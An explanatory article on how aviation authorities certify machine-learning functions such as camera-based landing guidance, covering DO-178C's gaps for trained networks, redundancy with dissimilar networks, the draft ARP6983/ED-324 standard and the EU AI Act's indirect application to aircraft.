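# Certifying AI in aircraft and spacecraft: transparency and evidence of consistent behaviour

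## How aviation and space functions are approved

Certification is the process in which a public authority decides whether an aircraft, or a piece of equipment on board, is safe enough to fly. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The applicant, usually a manufacturer, has to supply the evidence, and the authority judges whether it is good enough. Artificial intelligence (AI) enters the process when a function depends on a model trained on data, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. This complicates certification because, as the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges, the usual techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design.

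Spacecraft have no equivalent of an airworthiness certificate. A space agency, a customer or a licensing body decides whether to accept a function, and each applies its own rules.

### Requirements and means of compliance

EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning includes, for example, a camera-based landing guidance system studied with the company Daedalean. In a simple version of such a system, a camera in the nose films the ground ahead and a neural network locates the runway in each image. Ordinary software then uses that location to calculate how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, and a display shows the deviation to the pilot.

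The applicant first needs to know which requirements apply. Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations is the central one for equipment on large aeroplanes in the United States. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule, introduced its present form. The section requires the applicant to show that equipment works properly in the conditions the aeroplane will meet and that dangerous failures are rare enough, but it does not prescribe a method. A method that the authority accepts is called a means of compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes one in detail. The circular is not binding, so an applicant may propose another method, though the FAA recommends agreeing on it early.

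Europe divides the work in much the same way. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes EASA as specifying the regulations and publishing acceptable means of compliance, while industry bodies write the supporting standards. It also reports that in February 2026 aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. In the US, the FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for a model that no longer changes, but finds the software and hardware guidance for meeting them inadequate.

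### Severity and the one-in-a-billion target

The safety assessment first considers what the function does for the aeroplane, and only later how it works internally. The applicant lists the ways the function can fail and works out how each would affect the aeroplane, its occupants and its crew, given the phase of flight and the weather. A function can fail by stopping or by producing a wrong output, which is often worse. The FAA sorts the resulting failure conditions into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic.

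The severity class of a landing-guidance failure depends heavily on how pilots use the guidance, even when the camera and network are the same. If the guidance disappears on a clear day and a caption alerts the pilot, the pilot can look out of the window and land, and the applicant could probably defend a classification of minor. If the guidance drifts to one side of the runway in low cloud, without warning, while the pilot is following it, the aeroplane may hit the ground. A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic.

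The more severe the class, the lower the probability the rules allow. For a catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane the limit is about one in a billion per flight hour, and the International Federation of Airworthiness sets out the rough arithmetic behind it. Start from a goal of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assume that a large aeroplane has 100 failure conditions, each of which could cause a fatal accident. Sharing the goal equally among them gives

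10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

The 100 is a round number that was assumed rather than counted. Engineers calculate the average rate by dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur, over the whole life of every aeroplane of the type, by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, so a condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.06 times. The regulations call such a condition "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur even once in the life of the type.

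Meeting the probability target is not enough on its own. The FAA treats calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement, and generally regards a calculation alone as too uncertain to show that a failure condition is extremely improbable. The rules also require that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. The applicant has to assume that any one component will fail in flight, however reliable it is, and failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as one. Two copies of the same runway-finding network would make the same mistake on the same image, so a second copy adds little protection against such mistakes.

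### Development assurance levels

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break, but a design mistake is present in every aeroplane of the type from its first flight. Engineers traditionally caught such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can for simple equipment. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Applicants then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous this work must be, on a scale of development assurance levels (DALs) from A, the most critical, to E.

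Three industry documents govern most of the work.

- ARP4754B, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), governs how engineers develop the aircraft and its systems, from aircraft-level functions down to requirements for individual items.
- ARP4761A, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), governs the safety assessment, in which the applicant identifies failure conditions and analyses their causes and effects.
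- DO-178C governs airborne software, from planning through development and verification to the applicant's dealings with the authority.

These documents have standing because the authorities recognize them. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* and its European counterpart, EASA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, both describe DO-178C as a set of objectives, activities that meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met. Recognition sometimes lags behind the standards. For example, the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) is still active but names ARP4754A, the previous revision.

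The number of DO-178C objectives at each level shows how much the DAL changes the work. *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by the software verification tool supplier Rapita Systems, gives the counts in the last column below. The effects and probabilities are the FAA's for large aeroplanes.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
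| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant extra workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight extra workload, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

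The number of objectives increases most from level D to level C, where it more than doubles. It barely rises from B to A, but by Rapita Systems' count, 33 objectives need independence at A, compared with 21 at B. Independence means that someone other than the person who did the work has to check it. The FAA suggests that on a small uncrewed aircraft, level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

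The DAL also restricts which trained models can be approved. In the 2024 concept paper, EASA stated that it would at first accept no machine-learning constituent containing items at DAL A or B, because it did not yet have methods for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, where the training data do not include correct answers, the highest level it would accept was D. An applicant could therefore use a runway-finding network only where its worst failure would be classed as major, which would rule out guiding a pilot through low cloud with no other reference.

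Once the applicant knows the level, engineers derive system requirements from aircraft requirements, and item requirements from system requirements. They build the items, then verify the items, the system and the aircraft in turn. In the landing example, they start with a limit on how far the guidance may stray from the true path and derive narrower limits for the camera, the software and the display. Each narrower limit has to trace back to the one above it. A trained network interrupts that chain because nobody writes detailed requirements for its internal numbers to satisfy.

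If safety depends on the pilot noticing a fault, the FAA expects the applicant to verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not expect a probability of pilot error, because it considers such figures infeasible at present. Instead, specialists and pilots review the assumption that the pilot will respond correctly, with simulator or flight tests where the situation is complicated. The authority then decides whether the applicant has shown that all the requirements are met. If so, a new aeroplane receives a type certificate, which covers the design, and monitoring continues for as long as the type is in service.

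### Trained models, frozen and learning

A trained model gets its behaviour from examples, whereas in conventional software a programmer decides what the program will do in each case. In supervised learning, the approach that EASA's guidance treats most fully, engineers collect a large set of inputs and label each one with the correct output. In this case, the inputs are thousands of approach images with the runway marked. The model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A cost function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and a learning algorithm changes the weights to reduce that distance. After many rounds the engineers stop training. The model then usually gives good answers on the examples and, they hope, on new images.

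The network needs other software to crop and scale the camera image beforehand and to turn its output into a usable figure. EASA groups the network, this supporting software, and the hardware or software that holds the model into a bounded package called an AI/ML constituent. The existing guidance still applies to the rest of the system.

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", whose weights stay fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps adjusting itself in service. With learned AI, as with ordinary software, the version tested can be the same as the version in the aircraft. The manufacturer may record images from service and train a better version on them, but every new version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the model can be updated. A fixed model may still perform worse if conditions change, for example if airports adopt lighting that was absent from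 the training images. The FAA would deal with that through the same in-service safety programme it uses for other equipment.

A model that keeps learning does not fit this approval process, because nobody can qualify each version before it flies. The evidence would have to cover the learning process itself, including the chance that the model learns something false and performs worse. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests that such models may need new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

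### EASA's levels of AI

Besides severity, AI applications can be rated by their authority over decisions. EASA classifies them by how the work is divided between the system and the person who operates it (the end user).

At EASA's Level 1, assistance to humans, the end user makes the decisions and carries out every action. Level 1A covers systems that extend what a person can perceive or work out, and Level 1B covers systems that help the user choose a decision or an action. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, but the end user oversees it, can override it at any time and stays accountable. EASA divides this level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority to decide and act, either with a human monitoring remotely (3A) or with no human involved (3B).

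Landing guidance could fall almost anywhere on this scale. Displaying the deviation from the approach path is roughly Level 1A, and advising the pilot to break off the approach is roughly Level 1B. If the same network steers the aeroplane while the pilot supervises, the application is Level 2, and an aircraft that lands itself with nobody on board is Level 3. The DAL does not necessarily rise with the level, because a misleading Level 1 display can still cause a pilot to fly into the ground.

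EASA is still extending the scale at both ends. The 2024 paper gave guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that extends to Level 3, with comments due by 12 August. In September, in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators meeting in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) also described a Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", below the Level 1 where the 2024 classification started. Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information but doesn't interact directly with an end user and has no link to decision-making.

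### Three kinds of transparency

People who call for transparent AI in aviation may mean disclosing information to the authority, explaining the system to the people who work with it, or keeping records for later use. An applicant can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Disclosure is the oldest requirement and predates AI, because an authority has to examine a system to judge it. The 2024 revision of the FAA's circular carries out an instruction from Congress to stress clear documentation of technical details, failure modes and pilots' response times. For a trained model, EASA suggests that authorities also ask how the applicant selected and labelled the data, what the validation covered in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and what audit access and test evidence they need. An authority can review some of this itself, but some may need an independent assessor.

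EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how an AI application produces its results. Disclosing every weight in a network would explain almost nothing, because people could not tell from the weights how it reaches its results. The right explanation depends on who needs it. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators want details of how the system works internally, while a pilot a few hundred feet above the ground needs to know quickly whether to trust the guidance.

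EASA asks for data recording to monitor the system's safety continuously and to support investigations of incidents and accidents. These investigations can depend on which data are recorded. If the recorder stored the guidance on the pilot's display but not the camera image, an investigator could not tell whether the network had misread a good image or the camera had delivered a bad one.

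## Where software assurance falls short for trained models

DO-178C requires an applicant to trace every piece of airborne software to a requirement that justifies it. From the system requirements, engineers write high-level requirements for what the software has to do, then refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write source code directly from them. A compiler turns the source code into executable code, which testers check against the requirements. Trace records link the steps in both directions, so an engineer can find the code and tests for any requirement, and the requirement behind any line of code.

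With a trained model, both ends of this chain still largely work, but the middle does not. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) worked through the standard's objectives for a neural network whose weights stay fixed in service. They found that the supporting work (planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority) is achievable at any level of criticality, because it hardly depends on how the software computes its results. The problems are with the low-level requirements and everything that engineers normally check against them.

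### From requirements to code

System requirements can mostly still be written and checked for trained models. For the landing guidance, an applicant could write that the display must show the sideways deviation from the runway centreline to within two metres, in daylight, with visibility above five kilometres. Reviewers can check that requirement against the aircraft's needs, and testers can design tests for it. But it doesn't describe what a runway looks like. The network learns this from labelled images, so the images serve as part of the specification. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the intended behaviour as emerging implicitly from training. If no training image shows a runway half covered in snow, the written requirement may still apply to that runway, but the network has had no example to learn from.

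Low-level requirements are the hardest part of software assurance to apply to trained models. Dmitriev et al. propose using the trained model in their place. There is a precedent in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, which lets engineers write code from a design model, such as a diagram of a control law, instead of from text. A trained network qualifies in a narrow sense, because it consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can code without further explanation. But reviewers cannot read a network as they can a control-law diagram. They are supposed to confirm that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the level above, and they cannot judge the accuracy of a single weight, such as 0.0371, by itself. Moss (2023) explains that learned values do not usually correspond to physical requirements, so engineers cannot trace requirements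 directly to lines of code.

Designers often add details that nobody asked for, such as a filter that smooths a noisy sensor signal. DO-178C treats these as derived requirements, which the applicant must report to the safety assessors in case a harmless-looking detail creates a hazard. Training can add many such details to a model, and the applicant can't report them because nobody can list them.

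DO-178C remains most usable for the source code that runs the model on board. This code is a short set of loops that multiply and add, and a programmer can trace each line to the model's arithmetic. An applicant might try to treat the weights as data rather than design. DO-178C has a category for this, the parameter data item, which covers files such as configuration tables that change what software does without changing its code. But the applicant then has to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for a large network.

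### A test that covers everything and shows little

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. They can test a neural network this way too, but it is harder to say what a passed test proves. For conventional software, testers divide the inputs into ranges that the program handles in the same way, then test inside each range and at its edges, so that each tested value can represent others in its range. A network has such ranges too, but training sets their edges and no document records them.

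DO-178C also requires structural coverage analysis, a check on the tests themselves. Engineers run the requirements-based tests and measure which parts of the code they exercise. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unrequested function.

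A very small network shows why this check stops working. Suppose its input x is the aeroplane's deviation from the centreline in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. Its output y should be the distance from the centreline, regardless of side. The network has three hidden units, which are intermediate calculations between input and output, and the code is a single loop:

```
y = 0
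for i = 1 to 3:
    s = w[i] * x + b[i]
    if s < 0:
        s = 0
    y = y + v[i] * s
```

The `if` turns negative values into zero, which is the same as computing max(0, s), a common step in neural networks. Assume that training produced these nine numbers:

| Unit | w | b | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −5 | −4 |

A tester enters x = 3. Units 1, 2 and 3 give 3, −3 and −2, and the code sets the two negative values to zero. The output is 3, which is correct. This one test executes every statement and takes the `if` both ways. Because each decision contains only one condition, the test also meets the Level A criterion. A second test with x = −3 also gives the correct answer.

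If the aeroplane drifts 6⅔ metres to the right, unit 1 gives 6⅔, unit 2 gives zero and unit 3 gives 1⅔. The output is 6⅔ − 4 × 1⅔ = 0, so the display shows the aeroplane exactly on the centreline. At 10 metres the output is −10, which cannot be a distance because it is negative. These errors occur because unit 3 has no effect until the deviation passes 5 metres, and then it lowers the output. The coverage report still shows 100%.

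A programmer who wrote this fault by hand would probably have written a separate branch for deviations above 5 metres. The two tests would not have executed that branch, so coverage analysis would have flagged it, and reviewers would have found no requirement for it. In the network, that behaviour is encoded only in nine numbers, which an engineer could replace to get a different function without changing the code.

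Real networks behave the same way under this measurement. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier research in which one randomly picked input covered all of a network's code, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Researchers have proposed measuring coverage of the activity inside a network instead of its code, but in 2022 many of the new methods were still at an early stage.

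If a network took a single number as input, an engineer could find the fault by plotting a graph. But a greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) therefore consider statistical testing alone insufficient, because no finite set of tests can certify correctness across so many possible inputs. Engineers normally search for unintended functions using traces and coverage, but neither reveals much about a network. Applicants have to rely on statistical evidence from data the network was not trained on, which estimates how often the network is wrong but does not rule out any particular fault.

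### Repeatable but hard to predict

People often explain these difficulties by calling AI non-deterministic. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes standards for aviation equipment, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to the technology on the web page of its AI working group, *WG-114*. Zietsman (2026) argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that aviation's requirements break down for AI systems because the systems are non-deterministic.

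This is normally a mistake for a frozen network. A program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, and the small network above will output zero at 6⅔ metres every time. According to the glossary of the trade publication The Air Current, a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic. The hardware matters because computers round their results, and some processors add numbers in whichever order they become available. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Engineers can prevent these differences by fixing the order of the calculations.

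Bezzecchi and colleagues go further and describe the outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable", on the grounds that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. That is a reasonable description of typical behaviour, but not a guarantee. The small network is right at 5 metres and badly wrong less than two metres further out. An engineer can repeat any result as often as needed and still be unable to predict the result for an untried input.

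The incomplete specification makes this worse. If the camera image shows a runway under construction, or a taxiway lit like a runway, the requirements may not define the correct output. A tester then cannot be certain whether the network's answer is a failure.

Some AI systems do behave randomly. A large language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can then produce different answers, so a test that passed once may fail the next time. Zietsman's objection applies to these systems. Engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable fragment, which makes the output repeatable but no easier to predict.

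### Getting by with the existing standard

At Level D, an applicant can avoid the broken links because the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply. The applicant still has to write sound high-level requirements, test the executable code against them and show that the tests cover them all, which is possible for a network. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that an applicant can meet every Level D objective with standard methods, as long as the model does not learn in service. The FAA has since agreed a means of compliance for a Level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Both results depend on how little DO-178C demands when a failure would be minor, and the questions about the network's inner workings remain unanswered because Level D does not require applicants to answer them.

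Level C is harder because the missing objectives apply again. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to reach it with redundancy. Their system finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. They assigned it Level C because it can warn the crew or trigger automatic braking if, for example, the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without the controller's approval.

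They used two networks, each developed only to Level D, and tried to make them as different as possible. One is a fast single-stage detector written in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. Different people developed the other, a two-stage detector written in Python and trained on images from the X-Plane simulator. Each network draws a box around the sign and identifies its type. A safety monitor, written as ordinary software, passes on the first network's output only if the second identifies the same type and draws its box in roughly the same place. Otherwise the monitor marks the output as invalid.

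The team then examined 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. By their count they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the model instead of the executable code, and justified the other five by the redundancy. Their detailed analysis actually relies on redundancy for only four:

- identifying derived low-level requirements
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- showing that tests cover the low-level requirements
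- showing that tests execute every statement in a meaningful way

The fifth concerns how software components exchange data and control. They wrote that ordinary analysis would work for it but left it out of the study.

These four are the broken links described above, and the redundancy does not fix them. Nobody traced a weight to a requirement or found a useful measure of coverage. The redundancy is meant to limit the harm from a hidden fault in one network, because the other network will disagree with it, but this works only if the two rarely make the same mistake about the same sign.

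The study gives some reason to expect that both networks will be wrong together, but it measures little of this directly. Both sets of images came from simulators and followed the same written data requirements, which named three American airports and four kinds of weather. A condition missing from those requirements could easily be missing from both sets. The published trace records list 552 images tagged for distance, and at most 48 of them show snow. The team measured how closely the networks' boxes agreed, which is different from how often both networks are wrong together.

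They also set the agreement threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The monitor divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover and accepts any result above 0.32, so two boxes of equal size pass if they share about half their area. A threshold based on how much disagreement would be dangerous might well be different.

An authority might also object to using Level D networks in a Level C system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level just because a model is one component of a larger system. Including a second, dissimilar network and a monitor makes a stronger case for the lower level, but the applicant would still have to persuade EASA that the networks are independent.

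### Is the gap overstated?

Some certification specialists think people exaggerate the problem. Aerospace America's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe* reports that a 2025 panel rejected the claims that all AI is non-deterministic and that certifying aircraft with AI would require an entirely new set of assurance methods. The panel included Kim Wasson, who leads autonomy certification at the air taxi developer Joby; Robert Voros, who is responsible for product safety assurance at Merlin, a developer of autonomous flight systems; Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace; and Natasha Neogi of NASA.

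Their case starts from the system instead of the network. Avionics could mislead pilots long before machine learning, and engineers learned to deal with that through safety assessment, requirements and system design. The rules require pilots to understand how a system behaves, but not necessarily how it works inside. On this view, an applicant should work out what harm a wrong output could do and design the system to contain that harm, much as the runway sign team did with its monitor.

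The argument is strong where a wrong output does little harm or other equipment can catch it. It is weaker where the network is the only source of the information and a mistake could be catastrophic, because the applicant then has to show that the network itself is reliable. Most of the panel also worked for companies with a commercial interest in getting such systems approved. Cofer's position suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since he co-wrote with Bezzecchi the paper that lists where traceability and coverage fail. On the panel, he named unintended behaviour as the main way AI systems are unsafe and called for larger validation datasets.

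Christensen and colleagues find that researchers have shown trained models are compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C for selected applications, but that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran until September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

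### The 2021 gap analysis and the new standard

Industry began to document the problem when AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, published a study of machine learning in certifiable systems. By then SAE International and EUROCAE had set up a joint committee of companies, authorities and universities, which issued its gap analysis (AIR6988 at SAE, ER-022 at EUROCAE) in April 2021. That analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), reviews current standards for software, hardware and whole systems, both airborne and on the ground, and assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine-learning project.

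The committee concluded that the standards are insufficient on their own. According to the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, its first concern was that the standards do not provide for specifications made of data, which undermines requirements capture and traceability. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which conventional verification is poorly suited to finding. Designers and users may be unable to interpret what the model does. The committee was also concerned about connecting a component with a statistical error rate to conventional equipment whose designers expect definite behaviour.

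No existing standard was ready to fill the gap. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with the committee's draft objectives and found that only three covered more than half of the objectives.

The committee is therefore writing its own document, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. It wants authorities to recognise the document as a means of compliance, as they do with DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation given to the FAA, describes a deliberately narrow first issue. That issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service, and it excludes functions above Level C. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate subgroups are studying.

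The draft adds a layer between the system standards and the software and hardware standards, and leaves both in place. Engineers group the model and its data processing into a bounded constituent, much like EASA's, and write requirements for it. They then collect and check the data, train the model and verify it against those requirements. They must show that the trained model will maintain its performance on the aircraft's software and hardware before they hand it over for coding under DO-178C. Zietsman describes the change as a move from tracing code to tracing the history of the data and the model, and from definite behaviour to statistical limits on performance.

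So the standard would replace the missing links with different evidence. The trace records would show which data produced a given version of the model, but not why a weight has its value. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it defines correctness by performance thresholds and acceptable error. A detector that misses the runway in one image in a thousand could therefore count as correct if the requirements allow that rate, which the safety assessment would need to justify.

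Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. EASA has mainly worried that the standard might not arrive in time to support its own rulemaking.

The working group's page at EUROCAE lists ED-324 as a draft, with 31 December 2026 as the target for publication and 7 December as the date of the group's next meeting. The target has moved several times:

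- An earlier version of the page from EUROCAE gave the end of 2025.
- In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. It was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just invited more.
- EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026.

Given that record, publication by the end of the year looks doubtful. EUROCAE expects to publish worked use cases and supporting information in June 2027, along with an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

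### Arguing from a few properties

An applicant could also set the list of objectives aside and argue directly for what the objectives are meant to achieve. The FAA began work on this idea in 2016 under the name "Overarching Properties". The aim was to find a minimum set of properties such that the authority could certify any product that has them all. The certification group of DEEL, a research project based in Toulouse, sets out the three that remained by 2019 in its *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021):

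- Intent means that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want from the system.
- Correctness means that the implementation performs those functions correctly under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

None of the three properties mentions low-level requirements, source code or coverage, so an applicant with a neural network could choose evidence that suits it. The properties also fit the small network's faults fairly well. If the requirement is to give the distance for deviations up to 30 metres, and that range matches what pilots need, the network may satisfy intent. It fails correctness because an aeroplane can foreseeably be 6⅔ metres off the centreline. Unit 3 fails innocuity because the function does not need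 it and it hides a dangerous deviation.

An engineer can see all that only because the network has nine numbers. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can identify the parts that the function does not require, so showing innocuity is as hard as finding unintended functions under DO-178C. The DEEL group considers the properties too abstract to serve as a means of compliance until somebody refines them, and suggests that this leaves room for a set of properties specific to machine learning. The authority would also have more to judge, because each applicant could submit a different argument instead of a familiar list.

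EASA and the FAA have since defined the "Abstraction Layer", a set of criteria that any alternative method of development assurance must satisfy. A EUROCAE group is aligning a new software standard for lower-risk aviation with these criteria. According to EUROCAE, the group wants to cover AI among other new techniques, and thinks applicants often have to work to Level C when something between C and D would match the risk. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026) presented the draft for comment in July. The draft sets minimum development processes for the "specific" category, EASA's middle tier of risk for drone operations, without prescribing detailed methods.

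## How European law imposes transparency on aviation AI

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets transparency duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It came into force in August 2024 and covers nearly every sector, but most of it does not apply directly to aircraft. The Act obliges the European Commission to consider the high-risk requirements whenever it writes an aviation rule about safety-related AI. Aircraft makers will have to meet these requirements only after the Commission and EASA have turned them into aviation rules. In September 2026, EASA was still working on proposals.

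### The duties in Articles 11 to 14

Articles 8 to 15 of the Act (Chapter III, Section 2) set out the requirements for high-risk systems. Four of these articles concern transparency. They distinguish the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For a landing-guidance system, the manufacturer would be the provider and the airline the deployer.

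- **Article 11, technical documentation.** The provider must write it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It has to show that the system complies, and give authorities what they need to check this. Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include design choices, training data, test results and a plan for monitoring the system after sale.
- **Article 12, record-keeping.** The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it works in use.
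- **Article 13, information for deployers.** The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. It must come with instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it could become dangerous.
- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

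If these articles applied to the landing guidance, the manufacturer would have to document how it chose and labelled the runway images. It would also have to tell the airline if accuracy drops over snow, and give the pilot a way to disregard or disconnect the guidance.

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". It does not require an explanation of every output, so a manufacturer might comply with a network whose individual outputs nobody can explain, provided that the airline knows how to interpret them and when not to trust them. Whoever writes the aviation version will have to decide how much explanation a pilot or an authority needs.

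### Why the duties do not apply directly to aircraft

Annex I of the Act lists existing EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as lifts and toys, the Act applies alongside the product law. Article 2(2) exempts products under Section B, which covers aircraft and other vehicles, from nearly all of the Act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 2(2) in July 2026. For high-risk systems in Section B products, the provisions that still apply are Article 6(1), which defines the high-risk class; Article 60a on real-world testing; and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. Articles 11 to 14 are not among these provisions. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under supervision, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

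The EU AI Act's articles on conformity assessment and CE marking do not apply to avionics, so avionics that contain AI will not need CE marking under the Act. CE marking is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU product law. Avionics will still go through EASA's approval process. Some small drones carry CE marking, but under the EU's earlier drone regulation, 2019/945.

The Annex I entry for aviation covers only part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the main civil aviation law, usually called the Basic Regulation. The entry is limited to the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment. On a literal reading, AI in a crewed airliner is not high-risk under Article 6(1), because that article depends on the Annex I list. This makes little practical difference to the four transparency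 duties, because they do not apply directly to either kind of aircraft and the indirect route covers both.

The exclusion applies to the product and does not exempt the company that makes or flies it. From 2 December 2027, an airline that uses AI to screen job applicants, or a flight school that uses it to grade students, may have to meet the high-risk requirements directly, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment and the assessment of learning separately.

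Such companies must also support their staff's AI literacy. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, describes Article 4 as requiring a sufficient level of literacy. The Omnibus softened that duty, and companies must now take measures that support literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Article 108 and the Basic Regulation

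The indirect route is Article 108 of the Act. The Basic Regulation empowers the Commission to make detailed rules for each part of aviation, and Article 108 attaches a condition to some of these powers. RGPD's *Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* reproduces the paragraph that Article 108 adds to Article 17 of the Basic Regulation, on airworthiness. When the Commission adopts rules about AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act "shall be taken into account".

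The original Article 108 changed six articles of the Basic Regulation, and the Omnibus added the same condition to seven more:

| Domain | Articles of the Basic Regulation | Amended by |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | 17, 19 | AI Act |
| Air traffic management and air navigation services | 43, 47 | AI Act |
| Unmanned aircraft | 57, 58 | AI Act |
| Aircrew | 27 | Omnibus |
| Air operations | 31, 32 | Omnibus |
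| Aerodromes | 36, 39 | Omnibus |
| Air traffic controllers | 50, 53 | Omnibus |

The additions, which the legislators described as a technical correction, fill a gap in the original text. The human oversight in Article 14 depends on how the landing guidance is designed, how pilots are trained to use it and how airlines operate it. The original text required the Commission to consider the Act when it wrote rules for design, but not when it wrote rules for pilot training or airline operations.

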